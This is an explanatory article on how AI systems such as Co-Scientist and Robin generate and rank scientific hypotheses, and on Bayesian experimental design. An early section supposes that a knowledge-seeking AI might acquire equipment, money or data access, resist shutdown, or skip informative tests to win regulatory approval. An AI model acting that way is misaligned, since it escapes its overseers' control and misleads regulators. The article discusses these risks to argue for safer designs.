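# How AI can suggest experiments and speed up science without being given the goal of seeking knowledge

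## The steps of research, and what it means for an AI to have a goal in them

Research with artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from a program that predicts a protein's shape for a biologist to a system that reads papers, proposes an explanation, has a laboratory robot test it and picks the next test from the result. Scientists have long used programs like the first, but handing over the surrounding work, such as deciding what to test, is much newer. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) reviewed more than 50 systems from 2022 to 2025 and found most of them good at two or three stages of research and immature at the rest.

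The change has drawn attention from people who work on AI safety. A machine that decides what to find out next seems to be pursuing knowledge, and a capable machine pursuing almost any goal might acquire equipment, money or access that nobody meant it to have. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of current AI, has proposed avoiding this by building a system that only estimates probabilities, using the estimates to pick experiments, and leaving the acting to people. Whether that can work depends on what a goal is and which steps of research would involve one. An ordinary laboratory question can illustrate both.

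### One trip round the research loop

In the research loop, scientists observe something, form hypotheses that would explain it, choose an experiment that could distinguish between them, run it, and revise the hypotheses based on the result. Then they start again, usually with a narrower question.

Cancer pharmacologists go through the cycle of research steps whenever they ask how a drug works. A drug that stops tumour cells often binds several proteins, and it may not work through the one its makers intended. According to *Drug mechanism‐of‐action discovery through the integration of pharmacological and CRISPR screens*, this binding to multiple proteins contributes to the low success rate of drug development. The makers of OTS167, for example, meant it to block MELK, a protein that most types of solid tumour produce in excess. More than a dozen papers had reported that cancer cells stop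 multiplying when researchers suppress MELK, and by 2017 there were four clinical trials of OTS167.

The observation was that OTS167 stops cancer cells at very low doses. One hypothesis was that it does so by blocking MELK. The rival hypothesis was that it hits some other protein and that its effect on MELK doesn't matter. The published papers gave some reason to doubt the first. They disagreed about the stage of cell division at which the loss of MELK does damage, and many relied on RNA interference, a technique for turning a gene down that often turns down other genes as well. An AI can already help at this step by reading the papers, pointing out where they contradict each other and listing other proteins that the drug might hit.

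The next step is to choose an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Trying the drug on one more kind of tumour cell would be easy but would not distinguish them, because both predict that the cells will stop growing. In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) broke the MELK gene with CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and then gave the cells the drug. If OTS167 works by blocking MELK, it should take far more of the drug to stop cells without MELK. If it works through something else, the usual dose should be enough. A program that ranks candidate experiments could help with this choice.

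Running the test took a lot of bench work. Lin and colleagues cut the MELK gene at seven places in each of three cancer cell lines. In each line they also made three control cuts in DNA that cells can do without, which gave them 30 populations to grow and compare. Machines can do some of this work. Tie and colleagues list two early systems from 2023: BioPlanner, which turned plain-language descriptions into executable biological protocols, and Coscientist, which connected language models to liquid-handling robots.

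The analysis compared the doses of the drug needed to halve cell growth. In Cal51, a breast cancer cell line, that dose averaged 10 nanomolar in the control populations and 11 nanomolar in those with a broken MELK gene, and the two ranges overlapped. The drug worked just as well on cells that lacked its supposed target. The cells also seemed to grow normally without the protein: A375 melanoma cells doubled every 16.8 hours with the gene broken and every 16.9 hours with it intact. Because the method might have been too weak to detect an effect, Lin and colleagues also cut two genes that cells need to copy their DNA. In mixed cultures of seven breast cancer lines, the share of cells with those cuts fell 5- to 100-fold, while the share with a cut in MELK never fell by more than 2.5-fold.

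The last step is to revise the hypotheses. The posterior, which is the probability of each competing theory after the data have come in, shifts heavily towards "some other protein". The loop then starts again, because somebody has to find out which protein it is. Wei Li, in *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, describes a study that did this for a different cancer drug, OTS964. Earlier reports had named a protein called PBK as its target, but the true target turned out to be CDK11.

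*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems by how much of this loop they cover. At the lowest level, a model answers a question that a scientist has framed. Further up, a system carries out part of the work, such as a series of experiments, towards an aim that a scientist has set, and then hands back control. At the level of "full agentic discovery", it completes the whole loop. The loop is called closed when a machine's results feed into its next proposal without a person deciding each step.

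### Language models, agents and predictors

Most of the newer systems are built around a language model. This is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually then refine this base model with methods that include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are rewarded or penalised, and training adjusts the numbers to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code gives the right result. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them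 with mathematics, programming and science.

In the first stage of training, the right answer is already in the text. In reinforcement learning, anything that raises the score counts as success, including methods the designers did not foresee. This is one reason safety researchers worry more about reinforcement learning.

A language model by itself turns text into text. To do anything in a laboratory, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, stores results and operates tools. For OTS167, a scaffold might pass the published papers to the model, collect its hypotheses, send a protocol to a robot and return the readings to the model for the next round.

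An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into three components, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of things the system can do) and goal-directedness (favouring one outcome over another). A goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program has one because it picks moves according to whether they lead to a win. On their account, a base language model has no goal because its training only fits it to text that people wrote, though reinforcement learning from human ratings typically adds one. A scaffold, the code that runs the model, can add one too. For example, someone writes "find the target of OTS167" into the instructions, and the code has the model continue with what a person with that aim would do next, carries out the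 answer, and feeds back what happened. The model and code together are then an agent, though neither was one before.

A predictor only outputs probabilities for statements. Given the literature of 2016, it might assign a probability of 0.6 to the statement that OTS167 stops breast cancer cells through MELK, and 0.02 after the gene-editing result. A language model is not quite a predictor in this sense, because it predicts how likely a sentence is to be written, not how likely it is to be true. Papers published before 2017 repeatedly stated that cancer cells depend on MELK, so a language model trained on them would probably have repeated the claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on data that distinguish what people write from what is true, recording a paper's claim as something its authors claimed.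 Such a predictor could forecast what agents will do, including the lies they will tell, without being an agent itself. The paper's safety argument covers only the predictor, which the paper acknowledges someone could still build into an agent.

### Three parts that information can play

Suppose three systems read the OTS167 papers and all recommend disabling the MELK gene and then giving the drug. The recommendation alone would not show whether gaining information is a goal for each of them.

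Gaining knowledge could be the system's final goal, pursued for its own sake. Wei and colleagues describe full agentic discovery in nearly these terms. Their agent chooses actions to maximize the total information it expects to gain over an unlimited future, though later gains can count for less. Information gain is roughly the amount by which results reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. Breaking the MELK gene scores well by that measure, but so do many other actions. After answering the MELK question, the system would turn to whatever would teach it most next, whether or not that helped a patient. More sequencing machines, more computing time or access to other laboratories' unpublished records would all increase what it could learn later, and a shutdown would end its learning.

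An AI can also seek information as a means to another goal. Suppose the goal is to choose the right patients for a trial of OTS167. Triple-negative breast tumours, an aggressive type, produce more MELK than breast tumours with hormone receptors do, which makes patients who have them look like good candidates. If the drug does not act through MELK, that reason disappears, so the gene-editing test is worth running. The answer is useful to the system only as long as it could change the choice of patients. A system with a slightly different goal, such as one rewarded when regulators approve OTS167, might do better by never running the test. It could well benefit from information outside biology too, such as how the reviewers judge applications. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues counted knowledge of one's environment, including the people in it, among instrumental goals, which help with almost any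 other goal.

A system of either kind is knowledge-seeking, in that it chooses actions because they yield information.

The remaining possibility is to use information to rank experiments. People, or a few lines of fixed code, take a list of proposed experiments and score each one by how far its result would, on average, shift the probabilities of the competing hypotheses. A predictor can supply the probabilities. The hypotheses imply very different doses for the gene-editing test, but for one more tumour line they both imply a dose near the 16 nanomolar that Lin and colleagues found on average across a variety of cancer lines. The gene-editing test therefore ranks near the top of the list and the extra tumour line near the bottom. The score does not depend on whether anyone runs the experiment, and the list includes a new sequencing machine only if someone put it there. The score also does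 not measure harm. An unethical experiment can be very informative, so Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that estimates the harm of a proposal and blocks it above a set threshold.

In an earlier blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio took as his model a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. In the 2025 paper, the system's probabilities also guide the choice of experiments, which humans then perform or simulate. From this he and his colleagues conclude that agentic AI "may not be needed for scientific research".

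The distinction between a yardstick and a goal is not always sharp. If a robot always runs the top-ranked proposal, the ranking and the robot together behave like an agent that maximises information, at least one step at a time. This system is limited by its fixed list of proposals and its short horizon, which is the number of future steps it considers when choosing the present one. But a short horizon can undervalue preparatory work. Lin and colleagues had to edit their cells before they could learn anything from the drug, and a yardstick that scores single steps would rate the editing by itself as nearly worthless for finding out how OTS167 works. Someone has to write down the whole plan as one proposal. An agent with a long horizon would put the steps together unaided, which is probably the best practical reason for wanting one.

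Two questions remain. The first is how far AI speeds up research today. The OTS167 case suggests that the answer will differ from step to step, since software can shorten the reading and the design but not the 15 days over which Lin and colleagues watched their cells grow. The second is whether the speed-up requires a system that seeks knowledge, as its final goal or as a means to another, or whether a yardstick used by people and fixed code is enough. Wei and colleagues include the agent's own pursuit of information in their formal account of full discovery, while Bengio and colleagues think science can do without it. The answer depends a good deal on where the hypotheses and candidate experiments come from, because a yardstick can only rank those already on the list.

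## How language models generate and rank hypotheses

Language models can now generate hypotheses for people or code to rank. Two such systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Both generate more ideas than anyone tested, and both use a language model to pick the best by comparing them in pairs. According to Nature Asia, both teams intend a scientist to stay involved. Co-Scientist is unrelated to the similarly named Coscientist of 2023.

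### From a research goal to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold around Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. Each part of the scaffold, which the paper calls an agent, is Gemini with its own instructions and, in some cases, tools such as web search.

A scientist first writes down a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The goal can rule out techniques that the laboratory doesn't have. Gemini turns the goal into criteria for hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal, be plausible, new and testable, and not enable harmful research. A supervising component then divides computing time among the other components.

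The generating part searches the web for papers, summarises them and proposes a hypothesis that would go beyond them. It may also write an imaginary debate between experts and keep the hypothesis they end with, or work through a chain of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true.

A reviewing component criticises the hypotheses. A quick review without web search throws out those with obvious flaws, and the rest get a full review against the literature. In a deeper check, Gemini breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and evaluates each one separately. Web search matters a great deal for judging novelty. Gottweis and colleagues tested the reviewer on ideas from published papers, which should have scored low for novelty. These ideas averaged 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

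The surviving hypotheses compete in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. Every hypothesis enters with 1,200 points. Gemini compares two at a time and names a winner, whose rating goes up while the loser's goes down. In the usual chess formula, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

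After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is A's predicted chance of winning, and the constant K sets the size of the change. Two newcomers, both rated 1,200, have an even chance, so with K = 32 the winner moves to 1,216 and the loser to 1,184. A hypothesis that leads by 200 points should win about 76% of the time, so it gains little from a win. Comparisons take computing time, so the top hypotheses get a debate of several turns and the others get a single exchange. The debate format also nearly removed a bias towards whichever hypothesis came second in the prompt.

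The revising part takes the highest-rated hypotheses and fills gaps in their reasoning, simplifies them, combines several into one or deliberately tries something different. Each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis while the original stays in, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea. Another part summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the next round's instructions. For example, if most reviews of drugs for a brain disease cover whether the drug can reach the brain, the summary makes every later review cover it too. Gemini's adjustable numbers stay the same throughout, so anything the system learns during a run is in the text it carries forward.

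At the end, the scientist gets a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of research directions with suggested experiments. In a leukaemia project, an expert clinician wrote the goal in less than an hour, and choosing candidates from the output took about three hours. Google DeepMind (2026) has announced access for individual researchers, who remain responsible for how they use the output.

Across 203 research goals, ratings rose over the course of the run, but Gemini was judging its own ideas, so a high rating may not mean a good hypothesis. To check the ratings, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Results were less encouraging for open research questions. In a test built from recent biology preprints, a correct hypothesis got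 a better review score than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the summary of recurring criticisms, this rose to about 60%.

Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its lead was slim. Its average rank was 2.36, and a system ranked at random among four would be expected to average 2.5.

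### Robin and the return of results

Co-Scientist's tournament uses only text unless a scientist adds data. Robin alternates between reading the literature and analyzing experimental results, and it starts with only the name of a disease. In their 2025 preprint, *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye stop working properly.

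Robin's literature-search program reviewed 151 papers, and a language model used its reports to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Robin then wrote a report on a way to model each mechanism in cells in a dish. Another language model compared these reports in pairs and ranked the one on phagocytosis highest. Phagocytosis is the process by which cells of the retinal pigment epithelium swallow and clear debris. Robin then used about 400 more papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis, wrote a report on each, and ranked these reports by comparing them in pairs as well.

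Robin ranks the drugs with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each drug has a strength s and A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). This is the Elo formula with s equal to 10^(R/400), but Robin estimates all the strengths together from the full set of results instead of updating them after each comparison. Robin compared 300 randomly chosen pairs out of the 435 possible among 30 drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues used comparisons made by experts to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what chance would give. The judge chose the same winner 88% of the time when shown the same pair again, compared with 61% for the experts, though a consistent judge can still be wrong.

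People then ran the experiments and uploaded the measurements. A program called Finch wrote and ran code to analyse them. It did this up to ten separate times on the same data to see which findings recurred, and the conclusions went into the next round of proposals.

Ghareeb and colleagues originally let Robin decide which tool to use next. Robin almost always used the tools in the same order, so they replaced the choice with a fixed sequence. Letting it choose added little, at least in this project. Neither system needed a goal of gaining knowledge to produce its list, because the language models wrote and compared proposals and people decided what to test.

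### What the laboratory tests found

Co-Scientist's most extensive tests were on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses and gave the 30 top-ranked candidates for this leukaemia to oncologists, who picked five. The laboratory tested these on leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, on TK6, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the cells' viability, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. The dose of binimetinib needed to halve growth was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia lines, and much higher in TK6.

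Without a comparison set of drugs picked at random, or by oncologists working alone, it is hard to know how much of the three-out-of-five success rate is due to Co-Scientist. An earlier phase II trial had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients with mutations in RAS genes, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet had other treatment, but a test on cell lines can't show whether giving it earlier makes a difference.

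Gottweis and colleagues then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the list, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the TK6 control cells. Halving growth took 144 nanomolar in NOMO-1, 870 in HL-60 and 1,750 in MOLM-13, so the drug was weaker in the last two lines than in the control cells. According to Co-Scientist's review, researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, though not with this drug.

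Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the laboratory tested seven. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, meaning that the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in KG-1a cells, but only two were synergistic in both. In a separate project on liver fibrosis, experts selected three of the system's top-ranked targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues without harming the cells.

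The best evidence of originality comes from microbiology. A research group had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of mobile DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between so many species of bacteria. Co-Scientist was given only a little background and took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the group's answer: the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into different bacteria. Co-Scientist could not have copied the finished result from a paper. But this was one question, and the people who asked it already knew it had a good answer.

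Robin's first test covered five drugs from its list of 30, though FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number tested as ten. The laboratory fed the retinal cells beads that glow once swallowed, and compared treated cells with cells given only the solvent, DMSO. A compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats.

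In the second round, people tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the solvent, while a human analyst working from the same data got 1.75-fold. The analyst also subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe this correction as minimal, so the fourfold difference in the main result remains unexplained. The comparison with Y-27632 is uncertain because the laboratory used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Rodriques and colleagues report that the *Nature* version adds another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm, and tests in primary human retinal cells.

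Much of this was already implied by the literature. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had screened human retinal cells for compounds that increase phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the suggestion of Y-27632 to a single paper in Robin's search, which showed that it helped such cells from human donors. Ripasudil was then a natural next choice. Ghareeb and colleagues regard making such connections as the system's purpose, and the history of the cancer drug dabrafenib lends support to this view. Pharmacologists knew by 2010 how the drug acts, but it took another ten years and a mass screen to discover that the same action protects hearing.

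None of these experiments involved patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that Co-Scientist generated candidates that cell tests then supported, with experts guiding the process, which is about as much as the evidence shows.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A handful of hits chosen by experts can't show whether machine-made ideas are better or worse than scientists' ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford compared the two more directly in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. In their first study, experts who didn't know whether a person or a program had written each idea rated the program's ideas as significantly more novel. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the program produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

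In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the program, running on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the other 24. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the idea's core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts, again not told where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows.

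| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Scores for the program's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. Careless work doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated both groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea.

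Reviewers of an untested proposal have to guess whether it will work, and these reviewers guessed poorly. Scores given before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly correlated, and for the program's ideas the excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated. Selection probably makes this worse. A program that keeps the winners out of thousands of ideas will favour those that look good to its judge, whether or not they are. Co-Scientist's tournament and Robin's first ranking carry the same risk, because they compare proposals before anyone has tried them. The judge may also overlook novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

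Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models' ideas may well hold up better when someone tests them. The study also covers only one field, where an experiment takes weeks of programming but needs no laboratory. But better writing alone would not close the gap, since it also makes weak proposals more convincing.

### Where the list falls short

The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, in the models' training data and how developers train them.

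Scientists mostly publish what worked, so a model trained on their papers gets little information about abandoned syntheses or the unwritten adjustments that a recipe needs. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations, along with the risk of repeating errors in the literature. The early claims about MELK were such errors. Records of failed experiments can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed reactions was used to choose conditions for making new vanadium selenite crystals, more successfully than experienced chemists did.

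They next argue that training a model on people's ratings of its answers would push its hypotheses towards what the field already believes. Raters tend to prefer what is familiar, and earlier research found that this training makes a model's output less varied. To see how varied the output is, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies for new hypotheses extending each of 102 papers in materials science and biology. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, against 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Asking one model for ten hypotheses gave the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ones, and asking ten models for one each gave only 3.6.

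This is good evidence that consulting several models adds less variety than one might hope, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. All the models had read the same paper, which would make their answers more alike regardless of how they were trained. Attributing the effect to training on human ratings would require a comparison with the same models before that training. It would also help to know how varied ten scientists' answers would be. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

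They also worry that AI draws research towards whatever is easy to measure. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, a program can optimise how well a material conducts ions, but someone has to decide whether conductivity matters more than the cost of manufacture. Robin has a similar bias because it ranks disease mechanisms by the dish experiments that could represent them, so a mechanism that can't be studied in a dish is unlikely to rank highly. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied. Scientists who use AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the tools caused the narrowing.

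One reply is that human scientists are also biased and follow fashions. Bisht and colleagues answer that science as a whole corrects individuals through replication and criticism, and that asking more models won't provide the same correction if they all give similar answers.

 

The published record is missing data, and a laboratory that returns its results, including the failures, starts to fill the gaps. Robin's second round did this on a small scale when the success of Y-27632 led to ripasudil. The vanadium selenite study also supports this approach, and Bisht and colleagues themselves propose a public register in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it, so that the failures would be available to learn from. They accept that current systems are useful when people choose the problem or interpret the results, but they object to leaving people out.

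Returning results to the system helps only if the system uses them. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. The underlying model accounted for far more of the variation in success than the scaffold did. One remedy Bisht and colleagues suggest is to keep the beliefs outside the language model in a network of hypotheses, update their probabilities after each new result, and choose the next experiment by how much information it should yield.

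## Choosing the next experiment by how much it would teach

Choosing experiments by the information they should yield requires a rule for updating probabilities and a way to score experiments before running them. Statisticians had both long before language models existed, and they call the method Bayesian experimental design. It is most useful where experiments are slow or expensive. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) gives the example of protein crystallography, where one experiment can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

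### Bayes' rule and expected information gain

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory once a result has come in. Let P(T) be the probability of theory T before the experiment, and P(x | T) the probability of getting result x if T is true. Then the probability of T after seeing x is

P(T | x) = P(x | T) × P(T) / P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of the result averaged over all the theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. A theory's probability rises if it gave the result a higher probability than this average, and falls if it gave a lower one. Suppose two theories each have a 50% probability, and an experiment comes out positive 90% of the time if the first is true and 10% of the time if the second is. The average chance of a positive result is 50%, so a positive result raises the first theory's probability to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 90%.

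To score the experiment, we also need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, measured in bits:

H(T) = −Σ P(T) × log₂ P(T)

Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. If one is 90% likely and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. The experiment above removes 0.531 bits whatever the result, because a negative result would leave the second theory at 90%.

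In general, different results remove different amounts, and nobody knows the result in advance. The expected information gain of an experiment d is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(d) = H(T) − Σ P(x | d) × H(T | x, d)

The sum runs over the possible results. The average is never below zero, though a single result can leave people less sure than before. If the first theory already has a probability of 90% and the same experiment comes out negative, both theories go back to 50%.

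The British statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), building on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision, so the score doesn't depend on what the knowledge is good for. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), Rainforth, Foster and colleagues describe the measure as the most common objective in the field and typically the one that performs best.

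The same quantity can be calculated from the side of the results:

EIG(d) = H(X) − Σ P(T) × H(X | T, d)

The first term is how unpredictable the result X is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, to someone who knew which theory was true. The difference is the mutual information between theory and result, which equals the expected drop in entropy over the theories. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also derives this quantity, the expected information gain, from a forecaster who is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true theory. It is how much her average score would rise if she could see the result before forecasting.

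### Three experiments and their costs

Take the same two theories at 50% each, and three experiments that a laboratory could run.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result under theory 1 | Under theory 2 | Average entropy left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits |
| C | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

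To someone who can't tell which theory is true, all three results look like a coin toss. Knowing the true theory would make A's result fairly predictable and B's slightly so, but C's would stay a coin toss, so running C teaches nothing about which theory is true. A program that looked for the most uncertain result would still rank all three equally. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking people their favourite ice cream, which gets very unpredictable answers that are useless if the aim is to learn their taste in films.

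Now suppose B costs 1 unit and A costs 20. B yields 0.029 bits per unit and A yields 0.027, so a laboratory with 20 units to spend that always chose the experiment with the most bits per unit would start with B. It could then no longer afford A, and would run B 20 times in total.

Twenty runs of B give less than 20 times the information of one run, which would be 0.58 bits, because later runs partly repeat what earlier ones showed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of theory 1 after k positive results out of 20 are 1.5^(2k − 20) to 1. Averaging the remaining entropy over every possible k, weighted by its binomial probability, gives 0.577 bits. Twenty runs of B therefore give 0.423 bits, while a single run of A gives 0.531. Matching that single run would take about 28 runs of B.

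The ratio is misleading because it values every run of B as if it were the first. B's expected gain is 0.029 bits when the theories are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits once one of them has reached 90% probability. The ratio is a reasonable guide when the budget is large compared with the cost of any single experiment. With one expensive instrument and a fixed grant, it is safer to compare complete plans for spending the money.

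### When there are too many theories to list

The calculation is easy to do by hand for two theories with two possible results. But most scientific theories contain numbers that could take any value, such as the rate at which the body clears a drug, so even one theory has infinitely many versions. The average P(x) then has no simple formula, and it appears inside another expression that must also be averaged. According to Rainforth and colleagues, this computational difficulty was a major reason the method was little used in practice, along with disputes about Bayesian statistics and a shortage of expertise in the fields that might have applied it.

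The standard way round it is nested Monte Carlo, which replaces exact averages with random samples. A computer draws a theory according to its current probability and simulates a result from it. It calculates how probable that result was under the theory that produced it, then draws many other theories and calculates how probable the result was on average across them. The logarithm of the ratio is one estimate of the information gained, and the computer repeats the whole procedure many times and averages:

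EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σ log₂ [ P(xₙ | Tₙ, d) / ((1/M) Σ P(xₙ | T′ₘ, d)) ]

Experiment A shows why this works. In nine simulations out of ten, the result had a probability of 0.9 under the theory used to simulate it and 0.5 on average across the theories, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. In the tenth, the result had a probability of only 0.1 under that theory, which gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. The average over all ten is 0.53 bits, as before.

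The procedure takes a lot of computing because each of the N simulated results needs its own M theories. A thousand of each means a million calculations to score one experiment, and there may be thousands of experiments to score. The estimate is also too high on average unless M is very large. Even with the best balance between N and M, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for ordinary random sampling. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer correction schemes that remove the bias and bring the increase back down to four times. When an experiment has only a few possible results, a program can also go through them one by one, which avoids most of these problems.

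Another approach is to train a neural network to approximate the difficult calculation. The network might learn from simulated experiments to estimate the posterior from a result. Using its estimates in the formula in place of the true posterior gives a variational lower bound, a number that can't exceed the true expected information gain and equals it only if the estimates are perfect. Training a network this way saves work because what it learns from one simulated result carries over to the next.

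A lower bound also lets the computer adjust the network and the experimental settings together to make the bound as high as possible. This works because the bound can rise only through a better guess or a more informative experiment. Other approximations give an upper bound, and raising one could just make the approximation worse. An upper bound is still useful as a check, because the two bounds together show how far off the estimate could be.

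### Planning more than one experiment

The usual way to run a series of experiments is to score all the candidates, run the best, update the probabilities and score again. This one-step, or greedy, method can miss experiments that are informative only in combination.

Suppose a test would settle which of two theories is true, but there is a 50% chance that someone swapped the labels on the samples. Running the test alone gives no information about which theory is true, because a positive result could mean either one. Checking the labels alone gives none either, but doing both gives a full bit of information. A greedy method scores each step at zero because it judges each one on its own, much as it would undervalue the gene editing that had to come before the MELK test.

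One fix is to count the labels among the unknowns, so that each step scores 1 bit. But a system scored on every unknown may use up its experiments on details that don't matter to the question. The other fix is to plan ahead. The total information expected from a series of experiments is the sum of the expected gains at each step, so the best plan is the one with the largest sum, even if its first step looks poor. Finding that plan exactly is usually impractical, because the number of possible sequences of experiments and results multiplies with every experiment.

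Deep adaptive design does most of the planning before the real experiments start. A computer simulates many complete series of experiments and trains a neural network to choose designs that give the most information over the whole series. In the laboratory, the network takes the results so far and gives the next design almost at once, without recalculating any probabilities. Rainforth and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, report that in tests it makes better choices than greedy design and makes them faster. Long series and complicated experiments are still difficult for it. The network also learns from one model of the experiment, so a theory left out of that model at the start can't influence its choices.

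Trained policies like this also come closer to being agents. A policy network picks each action for the information it will yield over the whole series, and researchers have trained such networks by reinforcement learning with information as the reward. This is knowledge-seeking in the sense used here, but it is limited because the series has a fixed length and the network can choose only among settings of one experiment.

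### Looking for the best material instead of the true theory

Many automated laboratories use a related method, Bayesian optimisation, for a different purpose. It is used to find the battery electrolyte that conducts best or the molecule that binds most tightly, without needing to know why it does. The program keeps a statistical model that predicts how well each untested candidate will perform and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to test the candidate with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best one so far, counting any outcome that doesn't beat it as zero.

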